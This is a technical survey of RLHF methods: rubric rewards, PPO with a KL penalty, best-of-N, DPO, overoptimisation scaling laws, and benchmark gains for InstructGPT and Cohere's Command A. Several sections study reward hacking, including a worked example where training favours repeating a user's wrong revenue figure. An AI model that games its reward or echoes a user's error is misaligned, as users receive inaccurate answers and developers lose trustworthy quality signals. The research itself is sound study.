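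Suppose a letter about refunds must state the fourteen-day limit (essential, weight 1.0), should apologise for the late delivery (important, 0.7) and may include a tracking link (optional, 0.3). A letter with the right limit and an apology, but no link, scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. A letter that promises thirty days scores only 0.5, even with the apology and the link. A rubric writer can therefore specify how much each error matters, which is not directly possible with a ranking.

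Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving an AI judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. On 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent, against 23.9 for one trained on an AI judge's scores without a rubric. The test used physicians' rubrics, which probably favoured the method. A language model had written the training rubrics from reference answers. When it wrote them without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0, while rubrics written by people gave 34.8. The expert knowledge behind a rubric may therefore matter more than who writes it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria improved a judge's accuracy by about 27 per cent.

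*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with reward models trained on preferences, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. It uses everyday requests to chatbots. The researchers had a large model write a checklist for each request and grade pairs of answers against it, with short programs checking items such as required keywords. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant by DPO on the resulting preferences. For comparison, they chose the preferred answers with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same large model without a checklist.

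| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | AI judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (meeting every stated constraint) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (meeting detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests, corrected for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, corrected for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

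Checklists did best on requests with explicit instructions, and they never made the assistant worse. On general requests the Skywork reward model did better, so the paper's title is too strong. Both reward models also predicted preferred answers on a standard test better than the checklists did, but they were not consistently better for training. A reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences, which is what was measured for InstructGPT, is therefore an uncertain guide to how good an assistant trained with it will be.

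The clearest evidence on rubrics for professional work concerns grading finished work, not training. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had finance professionals grade spreadsheets for tasks such as valuing a company or planning a buyout. An AI judge's scores correlated at only 0.20 with the experts' when it used a rough guideline by someone without financial training, and at 0.62 when it used a detailed rubric by a finance professional. The judge still gave AI-made spreadsheets higher marks than the experts did.

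A rubric can also leave out much of what makes an answer good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rubrics and a fairly accurate AI grader. Three stronger AI judges then compared its answers with those it gave before the training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric for a letter can easily list what the letter should mention, but not every way it might mislead.

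Tone is also hard to write down. In *ProfBench* (2025), a set of rubrics written by professionals in finance, consulting, chemistry and physics, style accounts for only 3 per cent of the criteria. Comparisons can help find criteria missing from a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

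## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model it started from.

### One update

Ouyang and colleagues started the policy as a copy of an SFT model and gave it about 31,000 prompts from customers. The prompts needed no labels because the policy generated the answers and the reward model scored them.

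To see how one update works, suppose a user asks for a sentence for the annual report and writes that revenue "rose 20%, from 50 to 55". The true rise is 10%.

1. The policy writes an answer by sampling one token after another. Say it repeats the figure of 20 per cent.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished answer and gives a single score, here 1.5.
3. The training program works out how probable this answer is under the current policy and under the SFT model, which stays fixed. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.4 and the SFT model gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.29. The program multiplies this by the penalty weight β and subtracts it from the score. With β = 1, a penalised reward of 1.21 remains.
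4. PPO compares the penalised reward with a forecast of what the policy usually earns on this prompt. If the answer beat the forecast, PPO changes the policy's parameters to make its tokens more probable. If it fell short, PPO makes them less probable.

The forecast comes from a value model, a separate network trained alongside the policy. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy, because large steps make training unstable. The score covers the whole answer, so it takes many samples to separate the effect of a good opening from that of a wrong figure two lines later.

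Some later algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drop the value model. GRPO has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues found little difference in quality between PPO and GRPO. With their larger reward model and 16 answers per prompt, PPO averaged 53.6 across five tests and GRPO 53.9. But GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened its answers more.

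For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but very little compared with pre-training. The policy generates new answers throughout training, and the reward model, the value model and the fixed SFT model all have to process them.

### InstructGPT's objective

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

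E stands for an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the current policy's answers y. The reward model's score is r(x, y), while π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities of the answer under the policy and the SFT model. The weight β controls the size of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

The logarithm in the first term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the SFT model. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. Researchers use it to measure how much training has changed a policy, in units called nats.

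In the second average, z is a piece of text from the pre-training collection, and γ is the weight of this term. The term is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed, so the policy continues to be trained to predict ordinary text while it is trained for reward. Ouyang and colleagues call this method PPO-ptx, and call the version without the term (γ = 0) plain PPO. Their InstructGPT models normally included the term, which restored some of the skills that plain PPO had eroded.

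### The ideal solution

If γ is zero and the policy can take any probabilities at all, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its SFT probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one.

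At the optimum, every answer has the same penalised reward, r − β log(π/π₀). If one answer had a higher penalised reward than another, moving some probability to it would improve the policy, though it would also raise that answer's penalty. Setting the penalised reward equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

Suppose the SFT model has three possible replies to the user with the revenue figures.

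| Reply | SFT probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure to 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Repeats the 20% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Off topic | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.3 × e^1.5 = 1.34 and 0.1 × e⁻¹ = 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 3.01, gives the probabilities in the table.

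Training has almost eliminated the off-topic reply, which is the improvement a business wants. But the same multiplication has also made the wrong figure more likely, because the reward model scores it slightly higher. A smaller β strengthens this effect, and below a β of about 0.72, the policy repeats the error more often than it corrects it.

The average reward rises from 0.95 before training to 1.20 at β = 1 and 1.39 at β = 0.25, while the share of correct replies falls from 60 per cent to 54 per cent and then 21 per cent. A developer who tracked only the reward would miss this decline.

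The flaw in the reward need not be large. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that labelers prefer the reply with the error 62 per cent of the time. Labelers who didn't check the arithmetic, or who found the correction a little rude, could easily produce such a split. (The general condition under which this favours agreement with users is the subject of a theorem, discussed in a later section.)

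The value of β, the penalty weight, means little on its own. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that dividing every reward by β and then setting β to one leaves the solution unchanged. Halving β is therefore the same as doubling every reward, so two developers can't compare their settings without knowing the scale of their reward models. A small β also concentrates the policy on fewer answers.

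Real training only approximates the formula. The policy is a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot set each probability separately, and developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. The formula is still a good guide to the direction in which training moves the policy.

### Why SFT comes first

The ideal solution multiplies SFT probabilities, so an answer the SFT model would almost never write needs a very large reward to become common. In practice, reinforcement learning is limited further because it can only reinforce answers that the policy writes during training. Chaudhari and colleagues stress how large the search would be without SFT. The early Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ different 20-token texts. SFT puts most of the policy's probability on texts that at least attempt to answer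 the prompt, so most samples are worth scoring.

The penalty also needs a sensible reference model. If π₀ were the base model, the policy would be penalized for answering a request in cases where the base model would have continued the document. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, which in the standard recipe come from the SFT model. Staying near the SFT model keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

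*Zephyr* (2023), which describes a 7-billion-parameter assistant built from the base model Mistral 7B, provides the clearest test of leaving out SFT. When the assistant's developers applied DPO directly to the base model, it learned nothing useful from the preferences, and they say such models "perform terribly". After SFT, the same kind of preference data improved the assistant's chat answers. The experiment used DPO rather than reinforcement learning, but both depend on the reference model in the same way. When Rafailov and colleagues had dialogue preferences but no suitable SFT model, they made one by fine-tuning a base model on the preferred answers.

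Reinforcement learning without SFT can work when the base model already succeeds some of the time and a program can recognise success. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its initial accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition was 15.6 per cent, which gave training plenty of correct answers to reinforce, and it rose to 77.9 per cent. The Llama base model that Chu and colleagues trained on card puzzles lacked this initial supply of correct answers, and every run without SFT failed. DeepSeek's developers used both SFT and reinforcement learning for the full DeepSeek-R1, and they regard tasks whose answers cannot be reliably checked as an open problem.

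Instruction following is closer to office work, and *RLSR* (2025) provides some evidence against the usual order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It replaced SFT with reinforcement learning on the same human-written answers. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the policy's answer and the human one, calculated from numerical representations of the two texts. Its models followed instructions better than models trained by SFT. This reward gives partial credit to a poor answer, which probably makes it easier to start from a base model than a pass-or-fail check would. However, the method still depends on example answers, and running it after SFT improved results further. It therefore weakens the case for SFT as a training method more than the case for starting with examples.

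### Best-of-N

A developer can use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The SFT model's parameters do not change.

In the revenue example, the reply with the error has the highest reward, so the user receives it whenever at least one of the N samples contains it. With N = 4, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The user receives the off-topic reply only if all four samples are off topic, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Best-of-4 therefore has nearly the same effect here as reinforcement learning at β = 0.25. This failure comes entirely from selecting on a flawed score, not from the policy's parameters.

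Best-of-N also has a convenient formula for how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the SFT model's:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4 this is 0.64 nats, and for N = 1,000 it is 5.9. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. The sampling must be repeated for every request, and Rafailov and colleagues consider the method impractical even for moderate N. Best-of-N is more useful for testing a reward model, because it separates the quality of the scores from the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues found that PPO's gains on reasoning tasks were much smaller than those of best-of-N with the same reward models, so PPO missed much of the available improvement.

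### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy on labelers' comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the ideal solution to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy can therefore be read as the ideal solution for some reward. Z(x) is difficult to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. When two rewards are subtracted, it cancels. The gap between a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is

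d = β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) )

DPO puts this d into the loss that trains a reward model, −log [1 / (1 + e^(−d))], and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

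The table's figures for β = 1 show that DPO and PPO have the same target. The logarithm is 0.40 for the reply with the error and −0.10 for the correction, so d is 0.5, the gap between their rewards. If labelers mildly prefer the wrong figure, DPO learns that preference just as PPO does.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a human-written one. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36 and 26 per cent. Human judges preferred DPO's forum summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons.

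These results made a good case for DPO as the simpler method but did not show that it was better. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model they had used for DPO, and they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and others that found significant advantages for PPO. DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it begins to write.

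### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pushing the reward model's score up past the point where real quality stops rising. Developers had seen it happen, but measuring it would have required human judgements at every stage of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a model in place of the human judges.

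*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The paper then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-N, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

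The researchers write d for the square root of the KL divergence (a different d from the gap between rewards above). With a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score was

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later damage. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the distance the policy can travel before quality declines. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 samples and then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

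Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then improves true quality by half as much as it raises the score, but true quality still rises.

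Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should reduce this problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this. Some of InstructGPT's comparisons included answers from PPO models.

The gold model is also the experiment's main weakness. The experiment measures how far a proxy diverges from the model that labeled its data, but not whether those labels were right. If labelers prefer the reply that repeats the 20 per cent, a reward model that matches their preferences perfectly will score that reply higher too, and this kind of experiment would not reveal the problem.

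#### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve quality at a given distance from the SFT model. They warned that this result could depend on their settings.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents the KL penalty more favourably. It compares ordinary RLHF with a version that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied but does not penalise it for moving away from a reference model. Ordinary RLHF stayed stable, but the alternative was fragile and overoptimised severely at one model size, even though its KL divergence there was similar to that of two other sizes that had not collapsed. A KL divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another.

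The two findings are compatible. Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, which without a gold model means continuing to pay people to judge the answers. A penalty slows the drift without that monitoring. Even so, some recent developers use a very small penalty. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, gives a β of 0.00001 for preference tuning that ran for 500 steps at a time. The ideal solution for a β that small would put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer, so the short runs were presumably the main limit on drift.

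#### Later tests

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising forum posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference model, GPT-4's ratings of their summaries rose and then fell. With loose limits on the KL divergence, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although the study used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

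The same researchers tried correcting for length, the best-known shortcut, but the policies still overoptimised. They also found that a DPO-trained policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers barely predicted the quality of the answers it wrote. A developer therefore can't rely on the training statistics to choose a stopping point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the overall pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

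In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much further a policy can safely go with more comparisons. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most a policy can do with them is find the best of those answers. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Even in the most favourable case, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average answer.

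In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. This trend held for best-of-N and for an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. It also held for the two smaller proxies when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fit about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

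Their result also implies that the best KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A company with a few thousand comparisons should therefore optimise less than a laboratory with hundreds of thousands. It may even have too few to train a useful reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Neither experiment used human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, so these numbers are rough guides at best.

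### Larger policies gain less

In December 2024, Hou and colleagues tested whether RLHF becomes more useful as models grow. They kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters and increased the policy from 9 billion to 200 billion. The average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent.

Larger policies gained less from reinforcement learning even when the researchers used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so having a reward model smaller than the policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A larger SFT model starts with better answers and has less room to improve. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern on general instructions, where a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

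Longer training did not help much either. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as it trained on them. Its reward rose throughout, but its results on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Having the policy write four answers to each prompt instead of one was a better use of computation, although going from eight to sixteen added little and clearly hurt general chat quality. The researchers suspect that errors in the reward model limit RLHF.

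## Measured gains in instruction following and office work

InstructGPT is one of the few assistants whose developers had people judge the base, SFT and RLHF models on requests from real customers, so it is the best place to start in working out what each stage adds.

### InstructGPT on new customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so no customer in the test had contributed to the training data. They also kept at most 200 prompts from each customer to stop a few heavy users from dominating the results. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which labelers preferred a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. They used the largest SFT model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as being unsuitable for a customer assistant.

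A base model does badly with a bare instruction, so the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of sample requests and answers. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred the models trained with PPO, followed by the SFT model, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3. Mixing pre-training text into PPO made little difference to these preferences.

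Among the 175-billion-parameter models, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time and to prompted GPT-3's 71 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so an hour or two of work on the prompt removed about half of InstructGPT's lead. This fits OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone.

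Labelers preferred the answers of even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which costs far more to run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further work on this kind of training was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. The result doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one, because many commercial requests need little knowledge. On those requests, a model that attempts the task will usually beat one that just continues the text it is given.

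The test prompts could have given InstructGPT an unfair advantage, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The researchers therefore also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on the GPT-3 prompts.

Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the 40 or so who had. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from the training group's personal tastes. The result is weaker evidence of what customers prefer, because the same agencies supplied both groups and neither group knew what the customers needed the answers for.

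The gains also depended on the KL penalty coefficient, β. Even with pre-training text mixed in, people rated the answers poorly when β was 0 (no penalty) or 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. A developer who chose β badly could therefore have concluded that RLHF was of little use.

### Constraints, tone and invented content

Labelers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and attempted the wrong task less often. A manager who wants a reply under 120 words, with the order number in the first line, needs this reliability. But the model performed worse when a request combined several constraints, and it had trouble writing summaries with a set number of sentences.

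Some of the improvement carried over to requests that were rare in training. More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. It could also answer questions about computer code, which GPT-3 did only with careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated these abilities with chosen examples and did not measure how often the model showed them.

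The announcement includes results for the SFT model that the paper's summary leaves out. These figures combine models of all sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant (%) | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| Answers with invented content, closed-domain tasks (%) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA score (%) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

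SFT accounts for about three quarters of the gain in suitability for a customer assistant. This is plausible, since a few thousand polite example answers can teach a model to answer politely.

Ouyang and colleagues say in their summary that InstructGPT invented content on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a complaint, about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent of the time against 41). OpenAI gives 17.2 per cent for InstructGPT and 7.8 per cent for the SFT model. By either figure, InstructGPT invented content more than twice as often as the SFT model, so on this measure SFT produced the whole improvement and the RLHF recipe reversed part of it.

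Length may be part of the explanation. The SFT model learned from very short example answers, and a short summary leaves little room for invention. A longer summary that labelers find more helpful leaves more room for error. The researchers did not report inventions per sentence, which would test this explanation. The reward model may also have learned to favour detail that labelers did not check against the source, since the labelers' training instructions put helpfulness first.

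In 2022, the SFT model might have been the safer choice for a company that wanted summaries of complaints, even though labelers liked its answers less overall.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Many of them invite a common misconception. An answer is fully successful only if it is both true and informative, because a model could avoid saying anything false by always replying "I have no comment."

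The largest SFT model shows why both conditions are needed. An automatic grader judged 51.5 per cent of its answers true, up from 28.4 per cent for GPT-3. But only 27.1 per cent were both true and informative, compared with 25.1 per cent for GPT-3, so SFT had mostly replaced false answers with true but uninformative ones. After PPO, the share of true and informative answers was 75.2 per cent, or 68.9 per cent when pre-training text was mixed into the training.

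These gains are probably overstated. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic metrics exaggerated PPO's improvement. Based on human ratings, the researchers call the improvement small but significant, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. RLHF seems to have improved truthfulness on these questions more than SFT did, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

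InstructGPT also followed instructions to be cautious. When told to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain of the answer, the PPO models tended to decline questions that GPT-3 answered falsely. Under this instruction, the automatic grader rated 88 per cent of the largest PPO model's answers as true, but only 38 per cent as both true and informative.

The researchers measured toxicity by giving the models sentence openings to complete and scoring the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, with the largest models scoring 0.400 and 0.285 respectively.

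The training made the model more obedient rather than more polite. A company can therefore write its standards into the instructions, but the assistant may also follow a customer who manages to give it different ones. PPO added almost nothing to the gain under the polite prompt, where the SFT model scored 0.199 for toxicity and InstructGPT scored 0.196. In human ratings, the SFT model was the least toxic, but people also liked its completions least. InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

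### Other comparisons of the stages

Anthropic tested RLHF at about the same time, but without SFT on labelers' example answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a long description of a good assistant preceded every prompt. The researchers consider this close to ordinary prompting.

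Crowdworkers then asked the models for help with tasks such as editing documents and discussing plans, and chose the better of two replies at each turn. They clearly preferred the models trained on these choices to the context-distilled one. They liked the models still more when Anthropic collected new comparisons from the latest version and retrained roughly every week. The researchers also ran a controlled version with a fixed amount of data, to check that the improvement did not come only from having more comparisons.

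The experiment had no SFT stage, so it shows that RLHF can turn a roughly prompted model into a much better assistant, but not how much RLHF adds after SFT. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers in about 57 per cent of comparisons. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the test may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail. The model had also been trained on crowdworkers' preferences, while the writers had no chance to learn what crowdworkers liked.

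When Bai and colleagues applied RLHF on general conversation to models already trained on computer code, the models also did better on a Python programming test. The researchers suggest that the models had become better at following instructions in general. If so, preference tuning might help a company even on tasks that its comparisons do not cover.

A more recent comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025), applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same SFT model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama. KTO and ORPO are related to DPO, but KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines the SFT loss with a preference term. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

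All the methods were about equally accurate on prompts like those in training. On less familiar prompts, DPO and KTO did best, and the researchers report that SFT generalised worst, in line with earlier work by Kirk and colleagues. However, between the familiar prompts and AlpacaEval, one of the unfamiliar sets, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points for PPO and only about 14 for SFT. Only some preference methods therefore had an advantage over SFT, and it did not hold on every set of prompts.

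The differences in safety were much larger. On one set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave unsafe answers 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for DPO and 0.4 per cent for PPO. But Janiak and colleagues trained the SFT model only on ordinary instructions, while the models trained with preference methods also received safety examples, so the difference in data could explain the entire gap. ORPO, which includes an SFT term and did receive the safety data, still gave unsafe answers half the time. The method may also matter, but settling the question would require training an SFT model on the same safety examples.

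The same experiment shows a limit of best-of-N. Using the reward model from PPO training to choose the best of 16 SFT answers reduced the rate of unsafe answers only from 91.4 to 88.1 per cent. When the SFT model almost never writes a refusal, the 16 answers often include none. Sampling more randomly made the answers more varied and lowered the rate to 73.9 per cent, still far above PPO's.

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of its Tülu models from successive training stages, which allows another comparison. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) included these checkpoints in an experiment on open-ended programming. The experiment used 108 prompts, written by the researchers, that described a program's input but left its purpose open. An answer counted as valid if the program ran without error and returned something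 for every test input.

Preference-tuned models wrote a larger share of valid programs than SFT models did. This measure does not depend on anyone's taste, so it supports the view that preference tuning improves more than style. But it is a low standard, because a program can run without errors and still not be useful. Some of the comparisons also do not isolate the effect of the training stage. For Llama 2, the SFT model came from Tülu and the PPO model from Meta, and the two developers used different data.

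The gains also seem to depend on the kind of task. In the Olmo 3 results described earlier, DPO raised the score for chat quality far more than the score for following precise constraints, though the two tests use different scales. A business assistant whose writing people like much better may not have improved as much at keeping to a word limit.

### An assistant built for companies

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) is one of the few detailed reports on a model intended mainly for business. The model has 111 billion parameters and works in 23 languages.

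Cohere made six specialist copies of an SFT model, including ones for code, safety and questions about supplied documents, and merged them by averaging their parameters. It then trained six more specialists from the merged model, using preference tuning or verifiable rewards, and merged those too. This let separate teams work in parallel and choose the method that suited their subject.

To collect data for instruction following, Cohere generated prompts, mostly about business tasks, and had the model write two answers to each. Annotators rated both answers and, if neither was perfect, rewrote the better one. The rewritten answers became SFT examples and the ratings supplied preference pairs, so the same annotator's work provided data for both stages. Cohere also attached standing instructions to many prompts, such as to reply only in French or to avoid certain words. A company needs an assistant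 to follow instructions like these throughout a conversation.

After the second merge, Cohere ran a stage it calls polishing. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and Cohere trained it by SFT on the answer the reward model scored highest. Cohere then alternated between preference tuning on fixed pairs and online RLHF until human ratings stopped improving. Alternating made training more stable because one method often repaired damage done by the other.

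To measure the effect, Cohere had annotators write new prompts with several requirements each, such as a summary with a length limit. Other annotators compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's without knowing which was which. These are the model's win rates in per cent, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
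| General | 350 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| Code | 300 | 30.0 | 46.8 |

If the two sets of judgements were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points on 350 prompts. The gain on general requests is barely larger than that, but the gain on code is much larger. Averaged over all 800 prompts, polishing added about 11 points, which is also too much to be due to chance.

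This is good evidence for polishing as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The model had gone through SFT and preference tuning before polishing, and polishing began with more SFT. Polishing was also partly meant to repair faults caused by merging, so a developer who trained a single model throughout might gain less from it.

Cohere also reports that, in its experience, SFT was the more efficient way to make the model safe, and preference tuning was mainly useful for preventing needless refusals. This complicates the safety results of Janiak and colleagues. Unlike them, Cohere gave both methods safety data, so its experience is more relevant to a company choosing between the methods. But it doesn't give scores for the two methods side by side.

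Cohere built a test of 22 office tasks, including summarising meetings, extracting information and writing FAQs. Programs checked requirements such as word counts, and a panel of AI judges assessed tone and quality of language. Command A passed 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79.1 per cent for GPT-4o.

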